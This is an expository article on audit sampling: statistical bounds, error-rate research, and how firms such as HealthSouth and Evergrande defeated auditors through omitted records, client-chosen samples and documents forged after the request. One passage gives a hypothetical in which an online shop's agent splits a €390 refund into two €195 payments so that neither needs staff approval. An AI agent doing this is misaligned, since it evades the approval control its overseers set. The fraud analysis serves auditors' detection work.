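An auditor who expects some errors should plan for them. In Lakis and Masiulevičius's formula, the auditor multiplies the expected misstatement by an expansion factor and subtracts the result from the tolerable misstatement, which is the divisor in the sample-size calculation. If the auditor expects €250,000 of misstatement and uses an expansion factor of 1.6, the divisor falls from €1.5 million to €1.1 million and the sample grows from 100 to 137. One error with a taint of 0.4 would then give a bound of €1.35 million, and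 the auditor could accept the account. For this error, 124 picks would have been enough.

It is difficult to know in advance how much misstatement to expect. If the auditor's estimate is too low, the sample may be too small to support acceptance, and if it is too high, the auditor does unnecessary work. Lakis and Masiulevičius also object that monetary-unit samples can become much larger than those of other methods once auditors expect misstatements.

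### How many errors audits find

The best-known figures come from Johnson, Leitch and Neter (1981), who studied audits by a large accounting firm.

| | Receivables (55 audits) | Inventory (26 audits) |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of records in error | 2.4% | 15.4% |
| Lower quartile | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Upper quartile | 8.9% | 39.9% |
| Median share of dollars in records with errors | 4.0% | 18.6% |

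The last row, from a later paper by the same researchers, is the relevant one for monetary-unit sampling. Its shares are higher because large records are more likely to contain an error. The average size of an error did not depend on the size of the record, so large records tend to have small taints.

At the median error rate for receivables, a sample of 100 individual euros would be free of errors less than 2 percent of the time. An auditor who planned for no errors would nearly always fail to reach a conclusion, even if every error were trivial. Ordinary books probably have fewer errors than these figures suggest, because the researchers chose data sets with enough errors to show how the amounts were distributed.

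Durney, Elder and Glover (2014), in *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, examined 160 uses of audit sampling at one large firm after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules for American companies and their auditors. Errors were significantly smaller and less frequent than in earlier research, and samples were significantly larger. The paper suggests that earlier criticisms of audit sampling may not be a serious concern in most cases. One firm's files can't show that this is true of all firms, but they are a better guide to present practice than data sets selected for errors in 1981.

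Both sets of figures count only errors that auditors noticed. Researchers collected most of the data in this field from audit working papers, according to *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*. Caster, Massey and Wright point out that such studies assume either that few errors went undetected or that the undetected ones resemble the rest. This assumption seems reasonable for clerical mistakes but much less so for fraud, because someone has tried to make the records look right.

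Errors in receivables are usually overstatements, and a noticeable share have a taint of 1, for instance when a customer has paid in full and the firm has not recorded the payment. Inventory errors are overstatements and understatements about equally often. Ham, Losell and Smieliauskas (1985) found that errors in accounts payable, the sums a firm owes its suppliers, tend to be understatements.

### Understated, missing and zero records

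Monetary-unit sampling is poor at finding understatements. If a record that should show €100,000 shows only €10,000, its chance of selection falls from 20 percent to 2 percent. A record of zero can't be selected, however large the correct amount. A record missing from the ledger can't be selected either, but that is true of any sample drawn from the ledger.

The projection also works poorly when the sample does include such a record. The misstatement is minus €90,000, so the taint is −9 and the projection is −9 × €500,000, or minus €4.5 million. A wholly invented record below the interval projects to €500,000, so one understated record could cancel out nine invented ones. The Stringer bound avoids this only because it applies to taints between 0 and 1.

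Some auditors use a version of the bound that subtracts the projected understatements. Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, tested it on simulated accounts that contained both overstatements and understatements. At a stated confidence of 95 percent, the adjusted bound covered the true misstatement as little as 68 percent of the time. The adjustment deducts the full estimate of the understatements, with no allowance for the chance that the estimate is too large.

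Lakis and Masiulevičius advise auditors to remove negative amounts, such as customers' credit balances, and test them separately. National Academies Press gives the same advice for zero balances. Another proposal is to add a small constant to every zero, which gives those records a small chance of selection. For a firm's debts, the main worry is usually that something is missing, so the auditor does better to start from another source, such as suppliers' invoices or payments made after the end of the year.

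The method also needs records with amounts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to commission independent audits of their compliance, and *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) reviews the resulting reports. The accounting firm EY used attribute sampling throughout, explaining that other approaches do not apply where the population has no monetary balances. The online shop's auditor can sample euros to test whether the agent refunded the right sums, but whether it obtained an approval is a yes-or-no question, which suits attribute sampling.

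### How far the bound lies above the truth

A clean sample of 100 from the €50 million account gives a bound of €1.5 million, the lowest that a sample of that size can give. If 2 percent of the euros are misstated, with an average taint of 0.2, the true misstatement is €200,000, and the bound is at least seven and a half times as high. The formula treats any misstated euro that the sample might have missed as wholly false, because a clean sample doesn't show how large the missed errors would be.

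Berger and colleagues measured the excess by simulating accounts of up to 10,000 records, with a few large amounts and many small ones. They put errors in 2 to 10 percent of the records and drew samples of 100 to 500. When all errors were overstatements, the 95 percent Stringer bound was at least as high as the true error between 94 and 100 percent of the time, and usually more than 99 percent. At worst, with few errors and small taints, the average bound was 3.9 times the level that 95 percent of the sample estimates stayed below. With more errors, larger taints and samples of 500, it was only a few percent above that level.

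An excessive bound costs money because the auditor may draw more records or press the client to change an acceptable figure. But the excess depends on partial taints. In *Modified Stringer bounds*, Pap and van Zuijlen (2000) show that it disappears in large samples when every euro is either right or wholly false, so the Stringer bound isn't especially cautious for invented sales.

Auditors relied on the bound for decades without a proof that it delivers the stated confidence. Simulations supported it, but according to a National Academies Press publication, nobody had satisfactorily explained the formula. Pap and van Zuijlen report that by 2000 mathematicians had shown that, in large samples, the bound is at least as reliable as stated for confidence levels of 50 percent or more, and at most as reliable as stated for lower levels. Some British firms test low-risk balances at confidence levels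 as low as 33 percent, where an auditor using the bound may be running more risk than the stated figure suggests.

Bickel (1992) proved a lower limit on the Stringer bound's true confidence level for samples of ordinary size, but the limit is too low to be of much use. For a sample of 100 at a stated confidence level of 95 percent, it is 0.6 percent. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) still lists the bound's true confidence at the usual stated levels as unknown.

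### Other ways to set the limit

An auditor who wants a guarantee can get one by treating every tainted euro as wholly false. The taint of 0.4 then counts as a full error, and the bound is €500,000 × 4.75, or about €2.4 million, which is even further above the true error.

Pap and van Zuijlen favour another solution, the "all or nothing" method. The auditor makes a random draw for each tainted euro, so a euro with a taint of 0.4 counts as wholly false with probability 0.4 and otherwise as correct. Since every euro is then either false or correct, the attribute calculation applies, and the bound has at least the stated confidence at every sample size. In large samples its actual confidence is also closer to the stated level than that of the Stringer bound.

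In the worked example, the auditor would get €2.4 million 40 percent of the time and €1.5 million the other 60 percent. The average is €1.85 million, which equals the Stringer bound and gives that formula some intuitive sense when there is a single error. But two auditors with the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions by chance, which would be hard to defend to a client or a court.

Other bounds are meant to be tighter because they use more of the information in the taints. The multinomial bound sorts taints into 101 classes, from 0 to 100 cents in the euro, and finds the worst population that could plausibly have produced a sample as good as the one observed. The moment bound fits a flexible curve to the distribution of the estimate, and the parametric bound assumes a particular shape for the taints. Cox and Snell's Bayesian bound starts from the auditor's prior beliefs about the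 error rate and the average taint. National Academies Press calculated these bounds for a sample of 100 at the 95 percent level, as a percentage of the recorded total.

| Bound | No errors | One taint of 0.25 | Two taints, 0.40 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stringer | 2.95 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| Multinomial | 2.95 | 2.99 | 3.15 |
| Moment | 2.95 | 1.56 | 2.39 |
| Parametric | 2.95 | 1.52 | 2.38 |
| Cox and Snell | 1.18 | 1.82 | 2.48 |

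With a tolerable misstatement of 3 percent, an auditor who found the two errors would accept the account under the last three methods but not under the first two. Oddly, the moment and parametric bounds fall by almost half when the auditor finds an error. With no errors, they allow for taints of 100 percent, but they count a single taint of 0.25 as evidence that the other errors are small too. That is a lot to infer from one record, especially if the auditor is worried about fraud.

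The evidence on these methods comes mainly from simulations. In a comparison by Plante, Neter and Leitch (1985), the multinomial bound was tighter than the Stringer bound, and its measured confidence did not differ significantly from 95 percent. However, its true confidence level is unknown, and it requires much more computation as errors accumulate. In simulations, the moment bound's confidence was close to its stated level. The Cox and Snell bound depends on its prior, even with a sample of 500. *A Combined Bound for Errors in Auditing Based on Hoeffding's Inequality* reports a bound that was reliable in simulations with 120 picks and on average 13 percent smaller than Stringer's, or 24 percent smaller on real accounting populations.

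Berger and colleagues' own proposal reweights the sampled errors to find which totals are compatible with them. Its coverage was usually closer to 95 percent than the Stringer bound's, but fell to about 86 percent in some cases with samples of 100, where errors were rare and a few records were wholly false. The method also gives no result for a sample with no errors, so these samples, about 13 percent of the total at the lowest error rate, had to be left out of the comparison, although they are the kind that led Stringer to devise a new method.

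General-purpose statistical methods give limits with proofs, but the simplest are too loose for an audit. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that taints lie between 0 and 1, gives a limit of 12 percent of the total for a clean sample of 100, or €6.1 million in the example. In *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019) rediscovered a much tighter bound that Gaffke had proposed in 2005. They proved that it holds when every value is 0 or 1 and for some other distributions, and they found no violation in extensive simulations. As of 2021, there was still no general proof.

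A more recent approach changes the procedure as well as the formula. *Test Martingales for bounded random variables* (2021) describes a running score that the auditor updates after each pick. The score starts at 1. With a tolerable average taint *μ*, here 0.03, each pick with taint *T* multiplies it by

1 − *c* + *c*(1 − *T*)/(1 − *μ*),

where *c* is a number between 0 and 1 that the auditor fixes in advance. If the true average taint is 0.03 or more, the multiplier averages at most 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. An auditor who sees it reach 20 can stop and accept the account at 95 percent confidence.

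With *c* = 1, this takes 99 clean picks, about the same as the ordinary method. If one pick has a taint of 0.4, the auditor needs 115 clean ones besides it, compared with a planned sample of 124 under the Stringer bound. More importantly, the auditor may keep sampling after an error without raising the risk of a wrong acceptance, whereas extending an ordinary sample raises it. But with *c* = 1, one wholly false euro sets the score to zero permanently. With *c* = 0.8, a clean run takes 123 picks, and a run with one wholly false euro takes 190.

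These figures assume independent picks, so the same record could come up twice. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) covers sampling in which no record is picked twice, and adds a limit that doesn't rely on probability. If the auditor has examined records worth €30 million and found €100,000 of overstatement, the total overstatement must be between €100,000 and €20.1 million, provided that no record is overstated by more than its amount. The upper figure falls with each further record examined, and the method uses this limit or the probabilistic one, whichever is tighter. The selection weights can come from the recorded amounts or from an AI system's prediction of which records are wrong.

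Few auditors seem to use even the older statistical methods. Lakis and Masiulevičius cite a 2007 survey in which 5.3 percent of Lithuanian auditors used statistical sampling, and say that auditors in other countries also use judgement-based samples more often than statistical ones.

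## Who controls the list, the selection and the timing

Auditors choose their sample sizes using (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the chance that a sample of *n* records contains no faults, where *p* is the chance that a single pick turns one up. They take *p* to be the share of faulty records in the population. This is right only if the auditor draws from a complete list, the record-keeper can neither predict nor change the draw, and the documents existed before the auditor asked for them. A firm that controls any one of these may be able to reduce *p* to zero, in which case every sample comes out clean, whether the auditor examines 59 records or 5,900.

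### Debts and restrictions missing from the list

A sample drawn from the ledger can't reveal a missing entry, and a firm in trouble may leave out debts to appear to owe less. Suppose the wholesaler owes a pump maker €900,000 on 31 December and leaves the debt off its list of creditors. The list has 2,000 entries and adds up to the published total, which also omits the debt. The auditor can examine all 2,000 entries and find every one correct. The PCAOB calls this non-sampling risk, the risk of a wrong conclusion that would remain even if the auditor examined every record.

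Auditors usually look for unrecorded debts by sampling the payments that the firm makes after the end of the year, as the PCAOB also suggests. The pump maker wants its money, so the wholesaler pays it €900,000 in February. The auditor picks that payment from the bank statement, finds that the invoice is dated 12 December, and sees that the debt is missing from the December list.

The remedy assumes that the wholesaler pays within the weeks or months the auditor examines, and from a bank account the auditor knows about. Firms that are short of cash pay late, and they also have the most reason to hide a debt. If 59 sampled payments all match recorded debts, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of all payments in that period settled unrecorded debts, but the sample gives no limit on debts the wholesaler still hasn't paid.

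To find unbooked sales, the auditor starts from the shipping documents, assuming that the warehouse keeps only one series of them. If the delivery notes are numbered, the auditor can look for gaps, but a second pad leaves no gap in the first.

A list can also leave out part of the period. The PCAOB says that a sample for a test of controls should ideally come from the entire period under audit. If the auditor of the online shop samples refunds only from January to October, even a large sample will not show that staff stopped approving refunds in November.

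An auditor can cause an omission by not asking a question. China Evergrande, once one of the country's biggest property developers, defaulted in 2021 owing about $300 billion, more than any other developer in the world, according to AP's *Hong Kong regulators fine PwC $166M over China Evergrande audit* (2026). PwC audited its accounts for 2019 and 2020 and approved them without reservation. Hong Kong's audit regulator, the Accounting and Financial Reporting Council (AFRC), describes what went wrong in its statement of disciplinary action, *纪律处分行动声明* (2026).

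One finding concerns restricted cash, meaning deposits that a company can't freely spend, for instance because it has pledged them to a lender. PwC wrote to Evergrande's banks during the 2020 audit, but in 18 of the letters the field about restrictions was blank or crossed out. Official Chinese guidance told auditors to write "none" instead, because banks do not confirm blank or crossed-out fields. The banks confirmed nothing about restrictions, and PwC relied on their replies anyway. The AFRC found that 28.3 billion yuan of deposits were restricted, about 18 percent of the cash that Evergrande reported at the end of 2020.

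### False entries below the size that auditors examined

Even when the list is complete, a firm that knows which records the auditor will examine can put the false ones elsewhere. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that this happened at HealthSouth, a provider of rehabilitation and outpatient care with more than 1,800 facilities. According to the SEC's 2003 *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief*, accounting staff invented earnings to match Wall Street analysts' forecasts. Because higher earnings must be matched on the balance sheet, they added the same sums to the property and equipment of individual facilities, under a line called "AP Summary".

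HealthSouth's staff knew that the outside auditors questioned additions at a facility only above a certain dollar amount, so they kept the false ones below it. They also varied the sums, since equal increases everywhere would have looked suspicious. By the third quarter of 2002 the invented assets came to about $800 million, or a tenth of the company's reported assets. Spread evenly over 1,800 facilities, that is about $440,000 each. The SEC (2007) put the whole alleged fraud at $2.6 billion when the company's founder settled the civil case for $81 million.

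Examining every item above a cut-off gives no evidence about the items below it, where HealthSouth's staff were deliberately placing false entries. If the auditors had picked dollars at random from the total assets, 29 picks would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one from an invented asset, and splitting the false entries into smaller ones would hardly have changed this. Even if the staff had known the method and the sample size, they would have had no safe place to put a false entry. The auditors would still have had to recognize that the asset was false.

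The online shop has the same weakness. Its auditor samples refunds over €200, because only those need staff approval. If an agent paid a €390 refund as two payments of €195, neither would need approval and neither would be in the population. To catch this, the auditor has to add up the refund payments for each order before drawing the sample.

### Random, haphazard and chosen by the client

In random selection, the auditor numbers the records and a random-number generator picks the sample, so every record has a known chance of being chosen. The PCAOB also counts systematic selection, such as taking every hundredth record from a random start, as random-based. Systematic selection works if the client learns of the whole sample at once. If the auditor asks for record 37 on Monday and record 137 on Tuesday, the client can guess that record 237 comes next and has a day to prepare it.

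Haphazard selection means picking records without a system while trying not to favour any. The PCAOB accepts it for testing amounts, provided that every item has an opportunity to be selected. But nobody can calculate the chance of selecting a given record, and people who try to pick at random have habits, such as skipping the thickest files. A bookkeeper who has dealt with the same auditor for ten years may know those habits better than the auditor does. If the habits halve the chance of picking a deviation, and the true deviation rate is 5 percent, a haphazard sample of 59 will contain no deviations 22 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a random sample.

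A sample that the client chooses supports no confidence figure. PwC's audits of Evergrande are an example. Evergrande recorded revenue from flats before it had finished them and handed them to buyers. PwC's team tested for this by visiting building sites, a strong test in principle because an unfinished tower block is hard to disguise. But emails from the 2019 audit show that the team knew management was helping to choose the sites and asked management to choose them, according to the AFRC. In the 2020 audit, management did not want at least 37 of the 50 sites inspected, and PwC let it replace them.

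The 13 original picks that were left don't support any upper limit on the share of unfinished sites, because management had no objection to them. Otherwise, 13 clean picks would put that limit at 21 percent. A company that may swap any site it likes will pass as long as it has 50 finished sites to show. Evergrande had 798 projects by the end of 2020, so in principle 748 of them could have been unfinished. If PwC had treated the other 37 picks as auditors ordinarily treat missing paperwork in a test of controls, it would have counted them as deviations, a rate of at least 74 percent.

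The Chinese securities regulator had already criticised the site visits in 2024. It found that PwC deliberately left out of its samples the properties that Evergrande had marked "not allowed to visit", as Insurance Journal (2024) reported. Those properties had no chance of being picked, so the list was at fault as well as the selection. The regulator also found that 88 percent of PwC's observation records for 2019 and 2020 were untrue. Some homes that PwC considered ready for delivery were still vacant land when the regulator's inspectors later visited.

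Despite the swaps, some visits were to unfinished buildings. At least five projects had problems that team members photographed or described, such as missing windows, a crane on a roof and workers still inside. The AFRC found that PwC nevertheless concluded in its working papers that every property visited was ready for handover, as the company had recorded.

Even a small sample would very likely have exposed Evergrande's false revenue. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission found that the company had overstated its revenue by roughly 564 billion yuan over the two years, AP reports, which is about 57 percent of the roughly 985 billion it reported. An auditor who picked four yuan of the reported revenue at random, and checked whether the building behind each was finished, would have missed the problem only about 3 percent of the time.

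PwC is paying HK$1.3 billion in fines and compensation in Hong Kong. It acknowledged that its work "fell well below" expectations, although PwC Hong Kong (2026) says it settled with the securities commission without admitting liability or agreeing with the commission's conclusions.

To keep control of the selection, an auditor takes the complete list first, draws the sample privately and waits as long as possible to tell the client which items it chose. The list comes first because a client who already knows that the auditor will examine lines 37, 412 and 950 can put sound records on those lines before handing over the list. The auditor accepts a replacement only with a documented reason and some other test of the original item.

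This procedure depends on the client being unable to reproduce the draw. Audit software usually generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who has the seed, the program and the list can work out the whole sample. The procedure also depends on the auditor being willing to refuse the client. Work for Evergrande's group brought in more than 80 percent of the revenue of the PwC partner in charge, and the AFRC (2026) found that the firm's senior management had neither assessed this dependence nor dealt with it effectively.

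### Documents made after the request

During the audit of HealthSouth's 2000 accounts, the auditors questioned at least one of the invented assets, an addition at a particular facility. According to the SEC, accounting staff took a genuine invoice for something another facility had bought at a similar price, altered it to show the facility in question as the buyer, and gave it to the auditors. When the auditors asked for the asset ledgers of various facilities, the staff generated new ones, replacing "AP Summary" with the name of a specific asset that did not exist at the facility and leaving the amount unchanged.

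The staff did not need a false invoice for that asset until the auditors asked about it, and they learned from the request which document to make. Likewise, a forger who sees the sample learns which of the false records need supporting documents, which greatly reduces the work.

Suppose a firm has 1,000,000 sales entries, of which 3 percent are invented, and the auditor will examine 100 at random. The chance that the sample contains no invented sale is 4.8 percent. If the firm must prepare its documents before the draw, it needs false ones for all 30,000 invented sales to be certain of passing, and about 23,000 for an even chance. If it can make them after the auditor has named the 100 entries, it needs three false documents on average.

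| Share of sales invented | False documents needed before the draw | False documents needed after the draw, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30,000 | 3 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 10 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

If a firm invented one million sales and needed ten minutes to forge each supporting document, preparing them all in advance would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of work for one clerk. If it waited until the auditor requested a sample of 100, it would need only about 17 hours. With ten million sales, preparing everything would take ten times as long, but forging the sample would still take 17 hours. Sampling therefore reduces the work of a forger who waits for the request by the same proportion as it reduces the auditor's.

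A bigger sample doesn't help much. If the auditor examines 300 records instead of 100, checking and forging both take three times as long, but the forger still needs only nine documents instead of three.

The rules on missing documents give the firm a further reason to fabricate one. The PCAOB says that when an auditor can't examine a selected item, and treating it as wrong would change the conclusion, the auditor should consider other procedures. The auditor should also consider whether the reason the item is missing bears on the risk of fraud or the integrity of management. A dishonest firm can print a new invoice to avoid the scrutiny that an honest firm would face for losing one.

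One remedy is for the auditor to copy all the documents before drawing the sample, then check the 100 sampled documents against the copy, so that the firm gains nothing by making documents later. This assumes the firm can hand over a million documents in bulk, which is realistic for digital files but hardly for paper. It also shows only that a document existed on the day of the copy. A firm that made its 30,000 false invoices in advance would still pass, and AI systems have made that much easier.

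A tight deadline for producing documents is easier to arrange, but it works only if finding a genuine document takes less time than forging one. Ten clerks could do the 17 hours of forging in under two hours, while an honest firm with papers in an off-site archive might need a week.

The auditor can instead look for a record that someone outside the firm made at the time of the event. City authorities held official completion records for Evergrande's buildings. The AFRC found that PwC did not check the properties in its revenue samples against these records, and so missed that several had not been handed over by the end of the year. In another test, PwC recorded that it had traced every sampled project to a completion certificate and found no exceptions, although 20 of those projects did not yet have a certificate.

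An auditor who relies on outside records assumes that the outside party is real and sent the reply. PwC sent 231 letters in the 2019 audit and 249 in the 2020 audit to supposedly unrelated parties, asking them to confirm what Evergrande owed them. It judged the replies reliable without checking whether these parties were genuine businesses. According to the AFRC, 28 of the letters over the two years went to Evergrande's own group companies, at addresses that included the Evergrande name. In the 2020 audit, 179 of the confirmations, nearly three quarters of the total, had identical courier numbers, although they supposedly came from different suppliers.

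## The chance that an examined false record is recognised

When auditors calculate a sample size from (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, they assume that whoever examines a false record will recognise that it is false. But PwC had the Evergrande confirmations with identical courier numbers in its files and accepted them, so examining two hundred more replies of the same kind would have helped little.

### Sampling risk and non-sampling risk

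The PCAOB defines sampling risk as the possibility that the auditor's conclusion from a sample differs from the one the auditor would reach by applying the same test in the same way to every item. That definition compares the sample with a full check, not with the truth. If an auditor can't tell a forged delivery note from a genuine one, checking every item will lead to the same wrong conclusion as the sample.

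Non-sampling risk is the risk that an audit reaches a wrong conclusion for any reason other than sampling. Paragraph .11 of *AS 2315* gives two sources. An auditor may choose a procedure that can't achieve its purpose, such as writing to the customers in the ledger to find customers missing from it. An auditor may also fail to recognise a misstatement in a document under examination, which would make the procedure ineffective "even if he were to examine all items".

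A new version of the paragraph takes effect on 15 December 2026 as part of the PCAOB's *Quality Control Standard (QC 1000)* (2024). The wording on recognition stays the same. Only the last sentence changes. It drops a reference to a standard that the PCAOB is withdrawing, and it refers to the proper conduct of "a firm's audit" instead of its "audit practice". The PCAOB kept the December date when it revised the quality-control standard again in September 2026.

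In both versions, that last sentence says that planning, supervision and proper conduct can reduce non-sampling risk to a negligible level. It is hard to verify that they have done so in a particular audit. An auditor can calculate sampling risk from the sample size, but a sample in which the auditor finds no errors looks the same whether it contains none or the auditor missed them.

### Adding recognition to the formula

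Let *d* be the recognition probability, the chance that an auditor who examines a false record sees that it is false. For a single pick to expose the problem, the record must be false, which has probability *p*, and the auditor must recognise it. The chance of both is *p* × *d*, so the chance that at least one of *n* picks exposes the problem is

1 − (1 − *pd*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose 1 percent of the wholesaler's sales entries are false and the auditor examines 300. The sample will contain three false entries on average.

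| Recognition probability *d* | Chance of detection with 300 records | Records needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 299 |
| 0.8 | 91% | 373 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

The 3/*p* shortcut becomes 3/(*pd*), so an auditor who recognises one false record in ten needs ten times the sample.

A clean sample therefore limits *pd*, and the auditor has to divide that limit by *d* to get a limit on *p*. With 59 clean records, the upper limit on the share of false records is 5 percent if *d* is 1, 10 percent if it is 0.5, and about 50 percent if it is 0.1. If *d* is less than about 0.05, the sample sets no limit, because a population made up entirely of false records would produce 59 clean results more than 5 percent of the time. The same division applies to sums of money. A clean monetary-unit sample of 100 from the €50 million account gives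 an upper limit of €1.5 million if the auditor recognises every false record, and €15 million if the auditor recognises one in ten.

Noticing something odd counts as recognising a false record only if the auditor also records the problem. PwC recorded Evergrande's buildings as ready for handover even where its own team had seen unfinished work, so those visits exposed no more than if the team had seen nothing.

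### When one method of forgery passes every check

The formula multiplies the chances for separate picks, so it treats each false record as an independent chance for the auditor to recognise one. On that assumption, the chance of recognising at least one rises with the number of false records examined. If 400 of the wholesaler's 40,000 entries are false and *d* is only 0.1, an auditor who reads all 40,000 is almost certain to recognise at least one.

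This may be reasonable for clerical mistakes, which people make separately and in different ways. Forged records usually have a common origin, such as one template, one copied signature or one accomplice who answers the auditor's letters, so an auditor who accepts the first as genuine will probably accept the others.

Let *q* be the probability that the forger's method passes every check the auditor makes. If it doesn't, assume that the auditor recognises every false record examined. The chance of missing the fraud is then

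*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A larger sample shrinks only the second term. With *q* = 0.2 and 1 percent of records false, the chance of detection is 76 percent with a sample of 300 and 80 percent with a sample of 3,000. It never rises above 80 percent, whatever confidence level the auditor used to plan the sample. In this model the auditor recognises 80 percent of false records on average. If recognition were independent from one record to the next, the same average would give a 91 percent chance of detection with 300 records and 95 percent with 373.

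A forgery method can cause this problem without being perfect. Suppose the auditor recognises nine in ten forged records in half of all frauds, and one in ten in the other half. The average *d* is 0.5, for which the independent formula gives a 78 percent chance of detection with 300 records. The correct figure is 60 percent, the average of 93 percent for the crude frauds and 26 percent for the good ones. Recognising nearly all the crude forgeries helps little, because a sample of 300 would probably expose the crude frauds even if the auditor recognised fewer of their forgeries.

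The limit also affects how much a clean sample should reassure an auditor. If the auditor initially thought the wholesaler was as likely to be dishonest as honest, perfect recognition would let them bring the probability of fraud as close to zero as desired by examining more records. With *q* = 0.2, the probability stays at 17 percent or more, because a fraud of this kind still passes at least one time in five.

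Adding a different test can lower the floor. If two checks each miss a false record 20 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons, both miss it 4 percent of the time. If the forger prepared for both, the second check adds nothing. Where a single bank letter supports a large cash balance, as in the fraud at Parmalat, the auditor's chance of detecting the fraud is the chance of recognising that letter as false.

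### Confirmation letters with planted errors

Audit files list only the errors that someone noticed, so researchers measure *d* by planting errors and counting how many are detected. Most of these experiments use confirmation letters, which state a balance and ask the customer or depositor whether it is right. In these tests the recipient has to recognise the error, and *d* is the chance that an objection reaches the auditor.

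For his 1969 doctoral thesis, *On the Problems of Nonresponse and Improper Response to Confirmation Requests*, Sauls ran such tests at Michigan State University's employee credit union and at a large Chicago bank. He changed the balances in some letters by about 10 percent, with a maximum change of $500 at the credit union. He also describes an earlier experiment by Davis, Neter and Palmer, who printed a code number under the balance on customers' bank statements and then sent 200 customers letters with the wrong code. The table combines the two.

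| Error in the letter | Letters sent | Objected | Confirmed the error | No written reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings too high | 29 | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| Savings too low | 30 | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| Loan debt too high | 30 | 13 | 0 | 17 |
| Wrong code number | 200 | about 117 | about 66 | 17 |

As a share of the letters sent, *d* ranges from 43 to 83 percent. The groups are small, so these estimates are imprecise. For savers whose balance was too high, Sauls's 95 percent interval for the share who would object is 50 to 84 percent. If 1 percent of the records in a population were false, the chance of detection from 300 letters would be between 78 and 92 percent across that interval.

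The nine savers who signed for an incorrect balance accepted sizeable errors, averaging $423 in 1968 dollars. Savers seemed more likely to overlook errors in their own favour than errors against them, but the difference was not statistically significant. More than a third of the customers who replied to Davis and his colleagues missed the discrepancy in a code number, perhaps because they cared less about it than about money.

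By contrast, none of the borrowers in Chicago confirmed a debt that was too high, but more than half sent nothing back. Six telephoned the bank to complain but did not return the letter. In a real audit, those complaints would have gone to the firm under audit, where a dishonest clerk could have apologised and told the caller to ignore the letter. The auditor also could not treat silence as a sign of error, because after one request 57 percent of the borrowers with a wrong balance had not replied in writing, compared with 51 percent of those with a correct one.

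Sauls had tried to simulate a dishonest clerk in the credit union test by instructing the employee who kept the savings records to talk callers into confirming the wrong balance. But the employee was absent when people called, and colleagues told the callers to follow the instructions on the form. Sauls concluded that his recipients had probably given better answers than they would in an audit of accounts that really were misstated.

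The auditor can instead leave the balance blank and ask the recipient to fill it in, so that nobody can sign without looking. When Sauls tried this at the bank, 43 of 100 borrowers supplied a balance, compared with 72 of 100 who replied to the ordinary form. The blank form therefore prevents some careless answers but gets fewer replies. Sauls also pointed out that recipients who don't know the figure may ask the firm under audit for it.

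These results are almost sixty years old and come from private savers and borrowers. A company's accounts department might well catch more errors. But every recipient was a real customer, and only the savers whose balance was too high stood to gain by confirming the error. PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the current standard on confirmation, warns that the party who replies may have incentives or pressures to give a misleading answer. Caster, Elder and Janvrin (2008), in *A Summary of Research and Enforcement Release Evidence on Confirmation Use*, report that academic research has found confirmations to be of limited effectiveness for many of the claims that auditors test, and that SEC enforcement releases describe a number of false and forged ones. The planted-error figures are far too optimistic for cases where the customer is invented or an accomplice.

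Auditors appear to overestimate how often confirmations detect false records. Armitage's survey of practising accountants, *Accounts Receivable Confirmation Usage And Effectiveness*, found that they put the detection rate 20 to 40 percentage points above the rates in experiments. This can make their samples too small. If 1 percent of records are false, an auditor who believes that *d* is 0.9 needs 332 letters for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If *d* is really 0.5, the same 332 letters give an 81 percent chance.

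The auditor also cannot pick out bad confirmation replies by when they arrive. Caster and Sriram (1996), in *An Investigation of Confirmation Response Timing*, reanalysed a field experiment and found that the presence, size and direction of an error did not affect how long recipients took to answer.

### People checking documents for forgery

An auditor who requests a confirmation relies on someone with separate knowledge of the facts, but an auditor who inspects an invoice has only the document and perhaps some others to compare it with. The nearest well-studied task to inspecting an invoice is checking identity cards, where the checker decides whether the person presenting the card is the one in the photograph.

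Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, ran three online experiments with 78, 704 and 1,462 participants. Every participant judged 100 pairs, each showing a photograph or video of a face next to an identity card or passport. The researchers made 10, 50 or 90 of the pairs fake. When only 10 were fake, participants accepted a larger share of the fakes as genuine. Bar staff, police officers, border agents and security guards with at least a year's experience of checking cards did no better than people with none.

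The researchers attribute most of this to people tolerating more difference before they reject a card. Someone who has seen a long run of genuine cards starts to explain away a different nose or hairline. In earlier work, extra time and warnings about errors did not remove the effect.

If auditors react the same way, *d* depends on *p* and falls as false records become rarer. Suppose an auditor recognises 80 percent of false records when one record in ten is false, but only 40 percent when one in a hundred is. The required sample would grow from 36 to 748, about twice the 373 needed if recognition stayed at 80 percent. These recognition rates are invented, and findings about faces may not apply to invoices. But most auditors work for years without knowingly handling a forged document, so they have even more reason than the participants did to expect the next one to be genuine.

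A genuine document can also be used to support a false claim. As *You shall not pass* points out, watermarks and similar features don't help when the wrong person presents a real card. HealthSouth's staff did something similar when they altered a real invoice from one facility to fit another. *Face morphing attacks* tested a more elaborate version, in which a fraudster obtains a genuine passport with a photograph blended from two people's faces, so that both can travel on it. People were poor at spotting the blended images and training did not help, but a simple computer model did better.

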